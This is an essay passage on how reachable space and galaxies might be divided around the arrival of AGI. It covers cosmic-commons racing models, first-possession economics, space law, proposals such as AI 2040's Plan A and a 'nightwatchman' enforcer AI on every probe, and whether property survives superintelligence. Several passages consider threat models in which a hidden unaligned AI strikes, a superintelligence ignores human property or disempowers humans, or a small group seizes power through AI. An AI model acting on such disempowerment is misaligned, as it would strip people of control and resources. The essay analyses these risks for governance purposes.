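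### Why a frontier favours those who spend everything on moving

In these examples, a few actors decide how careful to be. Over a long enough race, selection could make their decisions matter less. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. The colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star system, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" to found new colonies further out. Each oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, and nobody can force the colonists to follow a common plan. Their values differ, or can change from one colony to the next.

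If the colonies at the front of the wave are multiplying, some of them could launch sooner or aim further and still leave at least one surviving colony each. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until no lineage can go faster without dying out. Each colony at the front then leaves one surviving successor on average, and the rest of its resources go into seeds that are lost on the way.

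Suppose a colony at the front has enough resources to launch 1,000 seeds, and one in 1,000 survives the journey. A colony that keeps half its resources for art or leisure launches only 500, so it leaves half a successor on average. After ten generations, its line is about a thousandth of its original size. It could avoid this by moving more slowly, but then it would fall behind the front. Eventually, only colonists who use everything for speed remain at the front, even if nobody wants them to live that way.

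If only one in a trillion ordinary seeds would survive a journey, one in a million seeds with twice the resistance to damage would survive it. Colonists would therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind the front inherit their ancestors' priorities, so they hurry to catch up and don't build anything that lasts. Hanson mainly wanted to explain why we see so many unused stars. A wave of colonists might have passed long ago, taking whatever allowed fast growth and leaving the rest.

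But waiting is sometimes the better way to stay in front. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction on the way, colonists at the front launch only after growth at their oasis has begun to slow. Hanson suggests that people who care about staying competitive wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until growth here slows too. Like Kennedy's travellers, they would wait because leaving later would get them further. So even an actor that cared only about expansion might wait at first, giving others time to respond.

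The model's other assumptions limit how far it applies to the AI transition. It leaves out improvements in technology, though a later version (Hanson 2008) justifies this by considering a future so distant that our descendants have already reached hard limits on technology. It also needs many generations of colonies for selection to work. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly directly from the solar system to every reachable galaxy, so selection would have very little to act on between galaxies, although it could still operate as colonists spread within each one.

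The computer scientist Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would need to work out a model to be sure. If the pressure did stay at the borders, a few large, well-governed regions might waste much less than thousands of small competing colonies.

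### Waste that a treaty could prevent, and values that reject the treaty

Suppose two equal groups are racing for a pool of galaxies, and each can burn a fifth of whatever it claims to travel faster. If neither does, each keeps 50% of the pool. If both do, each keeps 40%. If only one does, it claims 90% of the pool and keeps 72% after burning, while its rival gets 10%. Each group does better by burning, regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if they agreed not to.

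Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, and gives arms races and the burning of the cosmic commons as examples. He is fairly optimistic about it because everyone involved wants to avoid it. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would rather not burn material that could become paperclips, so humans could make a deal with it. Both sides would still have to verify that nobody was cheating, but neither would want the talks to fail.

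He worries more about what he calls locust-like values. Actors with these values want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no other use for them. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. They would gain nothing from a treaty against burning resources, because they want to burn them. In the example, they would count the fifth they burned as a gain, and their rival would count it as a loss.

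A treaty that divided the galaxies might still work if the locusts cared only about how much they eventually consumed. Each side could use its half as it liked. But the treaty wouldn't satisfy locusts that cared about speed itself, or that always preferred to have more.

Hanson's model suggests that the first colonists might burn resources reluctantly and welcome an agreement to stop, but that after many generations of selection, the colonists at the front would mainly value whatever kept them there. Carlsmith notes a similar pressure on any group that gains an advantage by valuing power for its own sake. An agreement would therefore be much easier to reach before the race than after millions of years of it.

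Nobody like this exists yet, and Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he can refute the strategy-stealing assumption by picking the value system that does best against ours out of all possible ones, and real competition may never produce it. He also doubts that a universe of locusts would be completely worthless, since beings that build spaceships have to be intelligent and might be conscious. But he thinks such a universe could plausibly be very bad, so he doesn't want to leave the race unrestrained.

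The locusts' advantage also depends on how much speed they can gain by burning more resources. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and saves nine million years over a billion light-years. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves only 900,000 years, though even that lead is long enough to take a galaxy before a rival arrives. But if dust sets a speed limit that cautious groups can also reach, burning more resources no longer helps.

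One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave an 80% chance that space favours defenders, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. But if space does favour defenders, that would also protect any galaxies that locusts reached first by burning resources.

### Expanding first and deciding later

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argues that people who want a good future can expand almost exactly as fast as colonizers who care only about expanding, because they can travel at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start using resources for what they care about.

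Having better goals would barely slow a self-copying probe. The probe already has to carry AI, maps of the sky and a vast store of technical knowledge. Instructions about what to do after the expansion might add one part in a billion to this data, and slow the probe by perhaps one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or about four days. The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends long before even this small delay would become decisive.

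Shulman also expects the waste to decline as the universe fills up, because a group burns resources to travel further and has nowhere further to go from the last galaxies it claims. Copying errors needn't turn the probes into locusts either, because computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct mistakes. Hanson agreed that a group could avoid the waste if it held a large part of the original frontier and had enough foresight and self-control to stop racing at the right time. Shulman replied that programming a probe to be patient is easier than finding a patient person.

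This also means that people needn't finish reflecting before they launch. The first probes could carry an order to obey later messages sent at light speed. If the probes flew at 99% of light speed and people took 10,000 years to decide what they wanted, the message would catch up about a million years after launch. By then the probes would have covered only about 1% of the distance to a galaxy 100 million light-years away. But the senders would have to trust the probes to obey, and make sure that no rival could forge a message.

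So skipping reflection need not give an actor much of an advantage in distant space, and wastefulness gives less of one than it first seems to. But expanding first and reflecting later doesn't help people who object to the means of winning. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, and pursuing good ends afterward wouldn't remove that harm. Expanding first doesn't help with dangerous AI either, because developers need to run safety tests before the AI can cause a catastrophe.

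### Stopping reckless actors before they leave

Christiano doesn't expect humans to depend on copying, because a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. If someone with 1% of the world's resources is openly building an unsafe AI, the people with the other 99% could cut off its chips and electricity without taking any comparable risk.

This reply is strong while everyone is on Earth, but it requires the majority to notice the danger, agree on what to do and act in time. In the strike by a hidden AI, the majority doesn't notice the danger. In the race between America and China, the majority may not agree on what to do, because neither country is a small minority that the rest of the world can easily overrule.

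Stopping a rule-breaker is much harder in space. In a 1998 email exchange about *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson discussed colonists who break the rules by slipping ahead of the wave of colonization. He called them "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before its land run officially began. Law-abiding colonists would travel below the maximum speed, and the resources needed to catch a sooner would rise roughly exponentially with its lead. If catching one a step ahead took ten times the usual resources, catching one three steps ahead would take a thousand times the usual amount, which even a 99% majority could find too much.

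To keep locusts from arising anywhere, a government might have to restrict who can settle space, build weapons or create new minds. Carlsmith fears that such control could become totalitarian, or could end discovery and experiment. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control, at least against locust-like values. The commenter who estimated the losses to locusts also argued for control because of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If physics allows someone to trigger it, a single reckless actor with very few resources could ruin everyone's claims. Preventing that would require monitoring almost everywhere.

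Restrictions would probably be lightest if they applied before launch, when there are few spacecraft and their builders still depend on factories on Earth. Dai pointed out to Hanson that once the wave of colonists had left, only those already near a rule-breaker could catch it without using many resources. The colonists would need to agree on the rules, and on who would enforce them, before they set out.

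## Rules for dividing unclaimed resources

Rules that colonists agree on before setting out would have to settle how someone comes to own a star. If the first to arrive keeps it, a fast actor can end up with far more than its initial share. If a treaty has already divided the stars, an actor that arrives early only gets an earlier start on the stars it was assigned. First-mover advantages therefore depend partly on law, which people can change.

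### First possession and the cost of racing

First possession is an easy rule to apply because it only requires finding out who came first, not weighing competing needs. The prospect of ownership gives people a reason to explore, but also a reason to spend money on arriving before everyone else.

The economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill described this waste on the American frontier in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990). Settlers could get free land by living on it and farming it, so many moved west before farming there was profitable and accepted years of losses to keep others from taking the land. If the government had sold the same land, buyers could have left it empty until it was worth farming.

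Suppose a farm costs $100 to set up, the interest rate is 5%, and the income the farm could earn grows by 3% a year. An owner with secure title would wait until that income reached $5 a year, because before then each year of delay saves more in interest than it loses in income. The farm is then worth $250, a gain of $150. If anyone can claim the land, someone will set up the farm as soon as it is worth the $100 it costs, which happens when it earns only $2 a year. That is about 30 years too early, and the race has used up the whole gain.

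Dean Lueck showed in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995) that racing wastes less when one claimant has much lower costs than the rest. If one settler can set up the farm for $40 while everyone else needs $100, that settler's own best time to start is when the farm earns $2 a year. The others would only begin to move in at that point, so the settler gains $60 and loses nothing to the race.

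When equally matched actors race to claim a resource, they can waste most of its value. If one actor is sure to win, the race wastes little, but that actor gets everything. A country with far cheaper rockets and robots than its rivals could therefore truthfully call first possession efficient.

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied a similar race in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Two firms choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and each can see what the other does and respond at once. Suppose the second firm to adopt makes a profit of 20, while the first makes 50 if it adopts at the ideal time and 10 less for each year it adopts earlier. If one firm plans to adopt at the ideal time, its rival gains by adopting slightly sooner, so each keeps moving its plan earlier. They stop at three years before the ideal time, when the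 first to adopt also makes 20 and so gains nothing by being first.

This result need not hold with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt late together. A rule that made early claims less valuable might therefore end a race.

Pre-emption removes the profit from being first, but an actor that spent nearly everything it had to reach a galaxy first would still own the galaxy. It also requires rivals who foresee the prize and can move in time, so it does little to restrain an actor that prepares in secret.

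### The Oklahoma land run

On 22 April 1889, the US government opened nearly 1.9 million acres in what is now central Oklahoma to settlers. The land was unclaimed only in a legal sense, because the government had first bought out the Creek and Seminole nations. At noon, soldiers gave the signal and about 50,000 people raced in. Each could claim 160 acres, so there was room for fewer than 12,000 farms. By evening, Guthrie and Oklahoma City, which had been little more than railway stops, each had perhaps 10,000 people.

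With more than four racers for every farm, their combined costs could easily have matched the value of the farms. If each farm was worth $1,000 more than it cost to work, all the farms together had a net value of about $12 million. The racers would have used up that amount if horses, supplies and lost wages had cost each of them $240.

Some people, the "sooners" whose name Hanson borrowed, had entered early and hidden near the best plots. The law denied land to anyone who entered before noon, but it was hard to prove who had, and the disputes lasted for years.

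One of them reached the Supreme Court as *Smith v. Townsend* (1893). Smith worked for the railway and lived lawfully beside the tracks. Soon after noon he moved his tent a short distance onto a plot and claimed it. The Court rejected his claim because the law excluded anyone already inside the territory at the signal, whatever their reason for being there.

Rules for space would face the same problem, since some actors will already have rockets, satellites and perhaps lunar bases when a division begins. Those who built them for ordinary reasons will have broken no rule, but they would still have a head start. Taking back a star that someone had claimed unfairly would also be much harder than taking back a farm, as a court could do in Oklahoma.

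First possession still has supporters. An opinion piece in California Globe calls for "space squatters" like the settlers who occupied frontier land before they had legal title. Some economic historians see the frontier squatters as evidence that property can grow out of use and investment before a government recognises it. The piece adds that space squatters would displace no owners, because nobody currently owns land on other worlds.

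### What space law settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from acquiring any part of space by first possession. It bans national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes disputes over whether the ban also applies to companies and whether it applies to material already dug up. According to Common Wealth, most people until recently thought it covered both, since private property needs a state to guarantee it.

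O'Brien argues in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* that excluding others from a place or resource amounts to appropriating it. On this strict reading, a permanent safety zone on the Moon would be illegal.

The United States reads the treaty more loosely. A 2015 law lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they extract in space, but disclaims American sovereignty there. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, which more than 50 countries have signed since 2020, hold that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* (2025) reports that Russia and China oppose this approach and defend space as common property.

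An earlier attempt to share the proceeds failed. O'Brien explains in *Beyond UNISPACE* that the 1979 Moon Agreement requires its members to create a system for managing resources, including "an equitable sharing" of the benefits. But the major space powers never joined, and no world body has clear authority over the subject.

The United Nations is still discussing rules for dividing resources in space. According to The Space Review, countries disagree on how to interpret the principles of the Outer Space Treaty, including the requirement that space activities serve the interests of all countries. A working group of the UN's Legal Subcommittee on outer space has a work plan that runs to 2027 and is supposed to produce recommended principles, which would not be binding.

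A company that can own what it extracts but not the place it comes from has a reason to dig too fast, which is another kind of waste that Lueck described. For example, two companies might sit beside a crater that holds 1,000 tons of ice, and either could quickly dig up all of it. The ice will be worth 50% more in ten years. If both wait and then share it, each gets the equivalent of 750 tons at today's price. If only one digs now, it gets all 1,000 tons. If both dig now, each gets 500. They would do better by both waiting, but neither can trust the other to leave the ice alone.

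The American law also does not limit how much one company may extract. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan turns half of Mercury into solar collectors. A company that did this could own every collector without claiming any part of the planet, and leave very little for anyone else. According to the Brookings Register, there is no viable commercial model for bringing space resources back to Earth to sell, so the dispute is mostly theoretical for now. That would change once machines in space could use the material to build more machines.

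### Why dividing things early is easier

People can agree on a division more easily before they know who would win a race. Suppose two equally strong countries each have an even chance of winning, and the winner would get 90% of the solar system and the loser 10%. Suppose each country must quadruple its share to double its benefit. Both would then prefer a guaranteed 50% to the gamble, and would accept as little as 40%.

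If one country pulls ahead and has a 90% chance of winning, it would refuse any share below about 78%, while its rival would accept as little as 14%. They could still reach a deal, but the leader would have to get most of the solar system. A treaty can therefore bring shares close to proportion if countries sign it early, but a late one may mainly confirm the leader's advantage.

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* gives another reason to act early. Countries or companies competing to be first on Mars, or to set up the first lunar base, could form lasting uncooperative habits. If separate groups settled space without rules, it would also be much harder for everyone to agree to ban a dangerous weapon or pause for reflection.

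Even an equal division requires someone to decide who gets an equal share. Foresight Institute's *Space development property rights legal considerations* criticises how countries divided radio bands among themselves. When each country gets one slot, a small country has far more than its people need and can sell the rest. Dividing by population gives countries a reason to inflate their population counts.

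AI would make that problem much worse if digital copies of people counted as claimants. A group with 1% of the population that doubled ten times by copying itself would have about 91% of the claims. The rule would have to count people as of a date before copying became possible, or treat a person and all their copies as one claimant.

### Dividing the galaxies in *AI 2040*

The most detailed recent proposal for dividing space is in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents its main scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

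Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why its authors moved the division of space into an epilogue and a supplement. They worried that discussing what kind of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, each person receives a claim to roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about one galaxy by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count. Owners may sell their claims, though the supplement describes a possible waiting period. All settlers must obey a few rules, such as bans on slavery and torture. The plan also sets aside a tenth of all resources for people who behaved altruistically.

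The supplement also considers releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on. This would greatly weaken freezing. In the earlier example, a country temporarily rises from 25% of world output to 90%. If countries divided all the resources in proportion to output during its lead, it would keep 90% of them. If they divided only a tenth during its lead and the rest after its share of output had fallen back to 25%, it would end up with 31.5%, assuming that owning most of the first tenth would not help it win a larger share of the rest.

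A comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a related proposal, suggests stages for a different reason. People could increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat. About 13 of these steps separate humanity's present energy use from the Sun's whole output, so people could learn from many mistakes before anyone left for other stars.

### Who ends up with the claims

One critic of the epilogue objects that tradable claims would turn wealth held before AGI into permanent ownership of the universe. Rich people could buy other people's galaxies, and nobody could later earn enough to buy them back. The critic cites Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people controlled the companies within a decade.

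How likely this is depends on the price. One rough estimate puts the market value of a galaxy between $250 and $25,000. The higher figure is the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. The lower figure is 1% of that and reflects a political limit, since a later government would probably call a sale of the whole universe at that price unfair and reverse it. At $250 each, all the galaxies would cost $5 trillion, which the world's billionaires could easily afford.

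In the comments on *AI 2040*, one reader doubted that most people would sell their claims. The world's assets come to about $62,000 per person, so if owners wanted $1 million for a claim, all the wealth on Earth would be enough to buy only about 6% of the claims. In Plan A, Americans receive a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few of them would need to sell. But growth on that scale would make the buyers much richer too.

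The critic would prefer to ban all sales of claims, as well as loans against them and thousand-year leases. Many countries already forbid people to sell their organs or sign away their pension rights. A ban would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, but it would also prevent those who start out richer from buying up other people's claims to space.

The critic also suggests dividing only the space within 1,000 light-years now and letting future generations decide about each further shell. Probes would need at least 1,000 years to cross each shell, so there would be time to decide. However, the owners of one shell would be closest to the next, and someone would have to stop them from taking it.

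### Jockeying for a larger share

The supplement warns that if people expect the universe to be divided according to bargaining power, they will spend the AI transition trying to strengthen their positions when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. In Tullock's contest, for example, two equal rivals can waste half the prize between them and still get equal shares.

The critic argues that this warning applies to the epilogue. If existing wealth can buy galaxies, people have the same reason to get rich before AGI arrives, even by taking reckless bets or opposing safety measures that would delay their profits. The tenth reserved for altruists might not help much, because people could learn to look altruistic.

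Plan A's rules for AI development also rely on bargaining power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that whether a training practice is allowed depends on a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". The essay argues that a real agreement limits what the parties can do with their power, while Plan A only helps them use it with better information. Countries might therefore be reluctant to sign it.

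A treaty has to give stronger countries a larger share, since a country that could win a race needs a reason to accept it instead of racing. But the treaty can base shares on the bargaining power countries had on a past date, so that nobody would gain by becoming stronger afterwards.

### An enforcer on every probe

Dividing resources achieves little if a colony can send out probes and take its neighbours' stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) develops an idea from the *AI 2040* supplement for preventing this. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a short list of universal rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property and does nothing else.

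The enforcer has to travel with the colonists because a distant government would be too slow. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years. Even then, each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave punishment to others. Forethought notes that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

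Under the proposal, the nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It would monitor large industry and the creation of new AI systems, and require every departing probe to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would also block launches that broke rules against racing, which would remove most of the pressure in Hanson's model to burn resources for speed. Colonies could otherwise govern themselves and could ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts with distant partners.

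The system would have to start with the first probe capable of winning a race, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up. A slow probe, or one that couldn't copy itself, wouldn't pose this problem. So before the first capable probe launched, someone would need the power to inspect or stop every such probe leaving the solar system. If one country or company had that power, it would also have great influence over the rules.

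Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks:

- **Bad rules could last forever.** If the rules were too broad or too hard to change, they could prevent moral and social progress. If they were too narrow or too easy to change, someone would find a way round them.
- **Every colony could fail in the same way.** A bug in one nightwatchman would be a bug in all of its copies.
- **People would live under surveillance.** The AI might have to monitor every large factory, which some people would consider a loss of freedom however well it behaved.

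Using several designs would reduce the damage from a bug but make some failure more likely. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design gives a 1% chance that every colony is unprotected. Using 100 independent designs gives a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, though each covers only a hundredth of the colonies. Several designs are better if a failure stays local, but worse if one rogue colony can destroy everyone. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy everyone.

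Around 10²¹ stars are within reach, so if each had a nightwatchman, each nightwatchman would need a lifetime chance of failure below one in 10²¹ to make even one failure unlikely. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make this possible. It would probably oppose nightwatchmen if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow rules.

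The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies for good. By then, nobody could race for anything or attack a distant neighbour, though a colony could still mistreat its own inhabitants.

The proposal would make shares permanent whether or not they were fair, because a nightwatchman that enforces property rights would protect a galaxy bought under a bad system just as well as one received under a good one. Getting the division right before launch would therefore matter even more than it does without enforcement.

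### Would rules made now survive AGI?

Treaties are easiest to keep when they require little sacrifice, and the Outer Space Treaty has required very little so far. Any member can leave it with a year's notice. If economies doubled every year, a country that gave notice would double its output before it was free to claim anything. If they doubled every month, its output would be 4,096 times larger by then, and other countries might be unable to respond.

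Arms control agreements have a mixed record of lasting. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone apparently speaking for the Plan A team put the chance that the deal between America and China would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. A division of space that depended on that deal is unlikely to be more secure than the deal itself.

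Ezell, who writes about space governance, grants that rules made before AGI may matter little, but expects parts of the present framework to survive. The values of the leading space powers would also become very important, and those powers are forming habits of cooperation or rivalry now. Countries could test flexible kinds of agreement for space before applying them to AI.

AI might make old rules more binding. If developers train AI systems to obey the law, and those systems later run the rockets and factories, they might refuse to break a treaty that their owners would ignore. But governments can change the law, and someone with enough control over an AI can change its instructions.

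Forethought suggests agreements that are temporary or that take effect only under stated conditions. For example, countries could agree now that if anyone's industry in space reached a certain size, nobody would make further claims until they had negotiated how to divide the resources. Each country would give up very little today, because it doesn't expect to reach the threshold soon. The agreement would still need inspections to show when someone had reached the threshold, and enough enforcement power to make whoever was ahead stop.

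I would put more weight on agreements of this kind than on detailed rules for a world nobody understands yet.

### Would anyone honour a claim to a galaxy?

All these proposals assume that property rights will still be respected. *Dos Capital* lists five conditions for today's investors to end up owning galaxies. Humans must survive, remain the main owners of capital, and make sensible decisions while dealing with minds far better than their own. Governments must avoid large-scale redistribution, and everyone must respect private claims indefinitely, however large they become. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three.

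One sceptical essay argues that expecting property rules to survive superintelligence shows a lack of imagination. Property has always depended on someone's power to enforce it, and superintelligence would replace the powers that enforce it now. The Aztecs' wealth didn't protect them from the better-armed Spanish. Several AIs might respect one another's property to avoid fighting, but they wouldn't need to include humans. Even an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

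A writer who had worked on *AI 2027* replied that AI might be aligned in a more ordinary way, to follow its developer's published instructions, serve its users and obey national law. The world after superintelligence would then develop from the present one. The writer added that an executive who wanted to seize everything would need many employees to help and would have to hide the plan from governments and competitors. Another commenter objected that a whole company might cooperate in taking power even if its chief executive couldn't do it alone.

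A third participant thought there was more than a 90% chance that superintelligence, if it came, would ignore human property. Otherwise, the few people in control of the AI might divide the universe among themselves and have the AI enforce the boundaries. That would be a kind of property, but people who already held shares in an AI company might not be entitled to any of it.

Another argument for property comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who studied contests in which animals can fight or back down. Suppose a territory is worth 50, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −100. If all animals defend what they reached first and retreat from what others reached first, each gets 25 on average and none is hurt. An animal that always fights gains 50 when the other retreats, but loses 25 on average when the other defends its territory. Its overall average is 12.5, so it would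 do better to respect first possession.

But if the territory is worth 200, respecting first possession brings 100 on average, while always fighting brings 125. The custom holds only when the harm from fighting outweighs the value of the prize. Galaxies are an enormous prize, so claims to them would be secure only if attacking them were ruinous, as it would be if space strongly favours defence. The example also assumes that both sides are equally strong, but a superintelligence might defeat humans without suffering any injury.

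*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs a reason to keep the custom. It argues that by default humans and AIs would each do best by disempowering the other, even though the conflict would harm both. Giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let both sides gain more by trading than by fighting. But these gains could disappear once AIs no longer needed anything humans could sell.

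The sceptics seem right that a legal claim would not protect humans from an AI that didn't care about the law. But the replies show that claims could still matter if humans keep control of AI. The rules for dividing resources would then mostly determine how much different groups of humans get.

### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano's point that a large majority can stop a minority suggests that the majority could also use rules to forbid a rival to launch. If it can do this, it doesn't have to match the rival's speed, secrecy or recklessness, or work out in advance how much the rival would gain. But it has to find the rival, agree to act, and act while the rival is still within reach.

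Plan A gives some idea of what finding a rival would take. It estimates that American and Chinese inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips by tracing sales records and looking for data centres that use as much power as cities. The other 1.5% is close to the 1% that Christiano gives his unaligned AI. Plan A calculates that a secret project with that much computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The comment that gave the deal even odds also gave about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts by 2040 without being detected.

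Chips are unusually easy to control because only a few factories can make them. Probes might be much harder to control. A small probe that could copy itself would need only one successful launch, and if inspectors caught 90% of illegal launches, a group that made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

The majority could still overtake an escaped probe bound for a distant galaxy by sending faster probes, but an escaped probe might claim a nearby star before the majority could respond.

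Agreeing to act is difficult even when everyone can see the danger. Suppose a grab by one actor would make each of 99 others lose half a unit, and preventing it would take ten units. Prevention would save the group 49.5 units, but no one would use ten units alone to save half a unit. They would need to decide in advance how much each would contribute and who could give the order to act. In Plan A, the United States and China hold most of that power.

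The majority also has to limit itself. If 51% of the world can stop launches by the other 49%, it can use that power to protect everyone's share or to take the minority's. A minority that expected to lose its share would try to launch before the majority was ready to stop it. The power to stop launches is much safer if the rules also guarantee each law-abiding group its share, and if inspectors can stop the majority's own launches when the majority breaks the rules.
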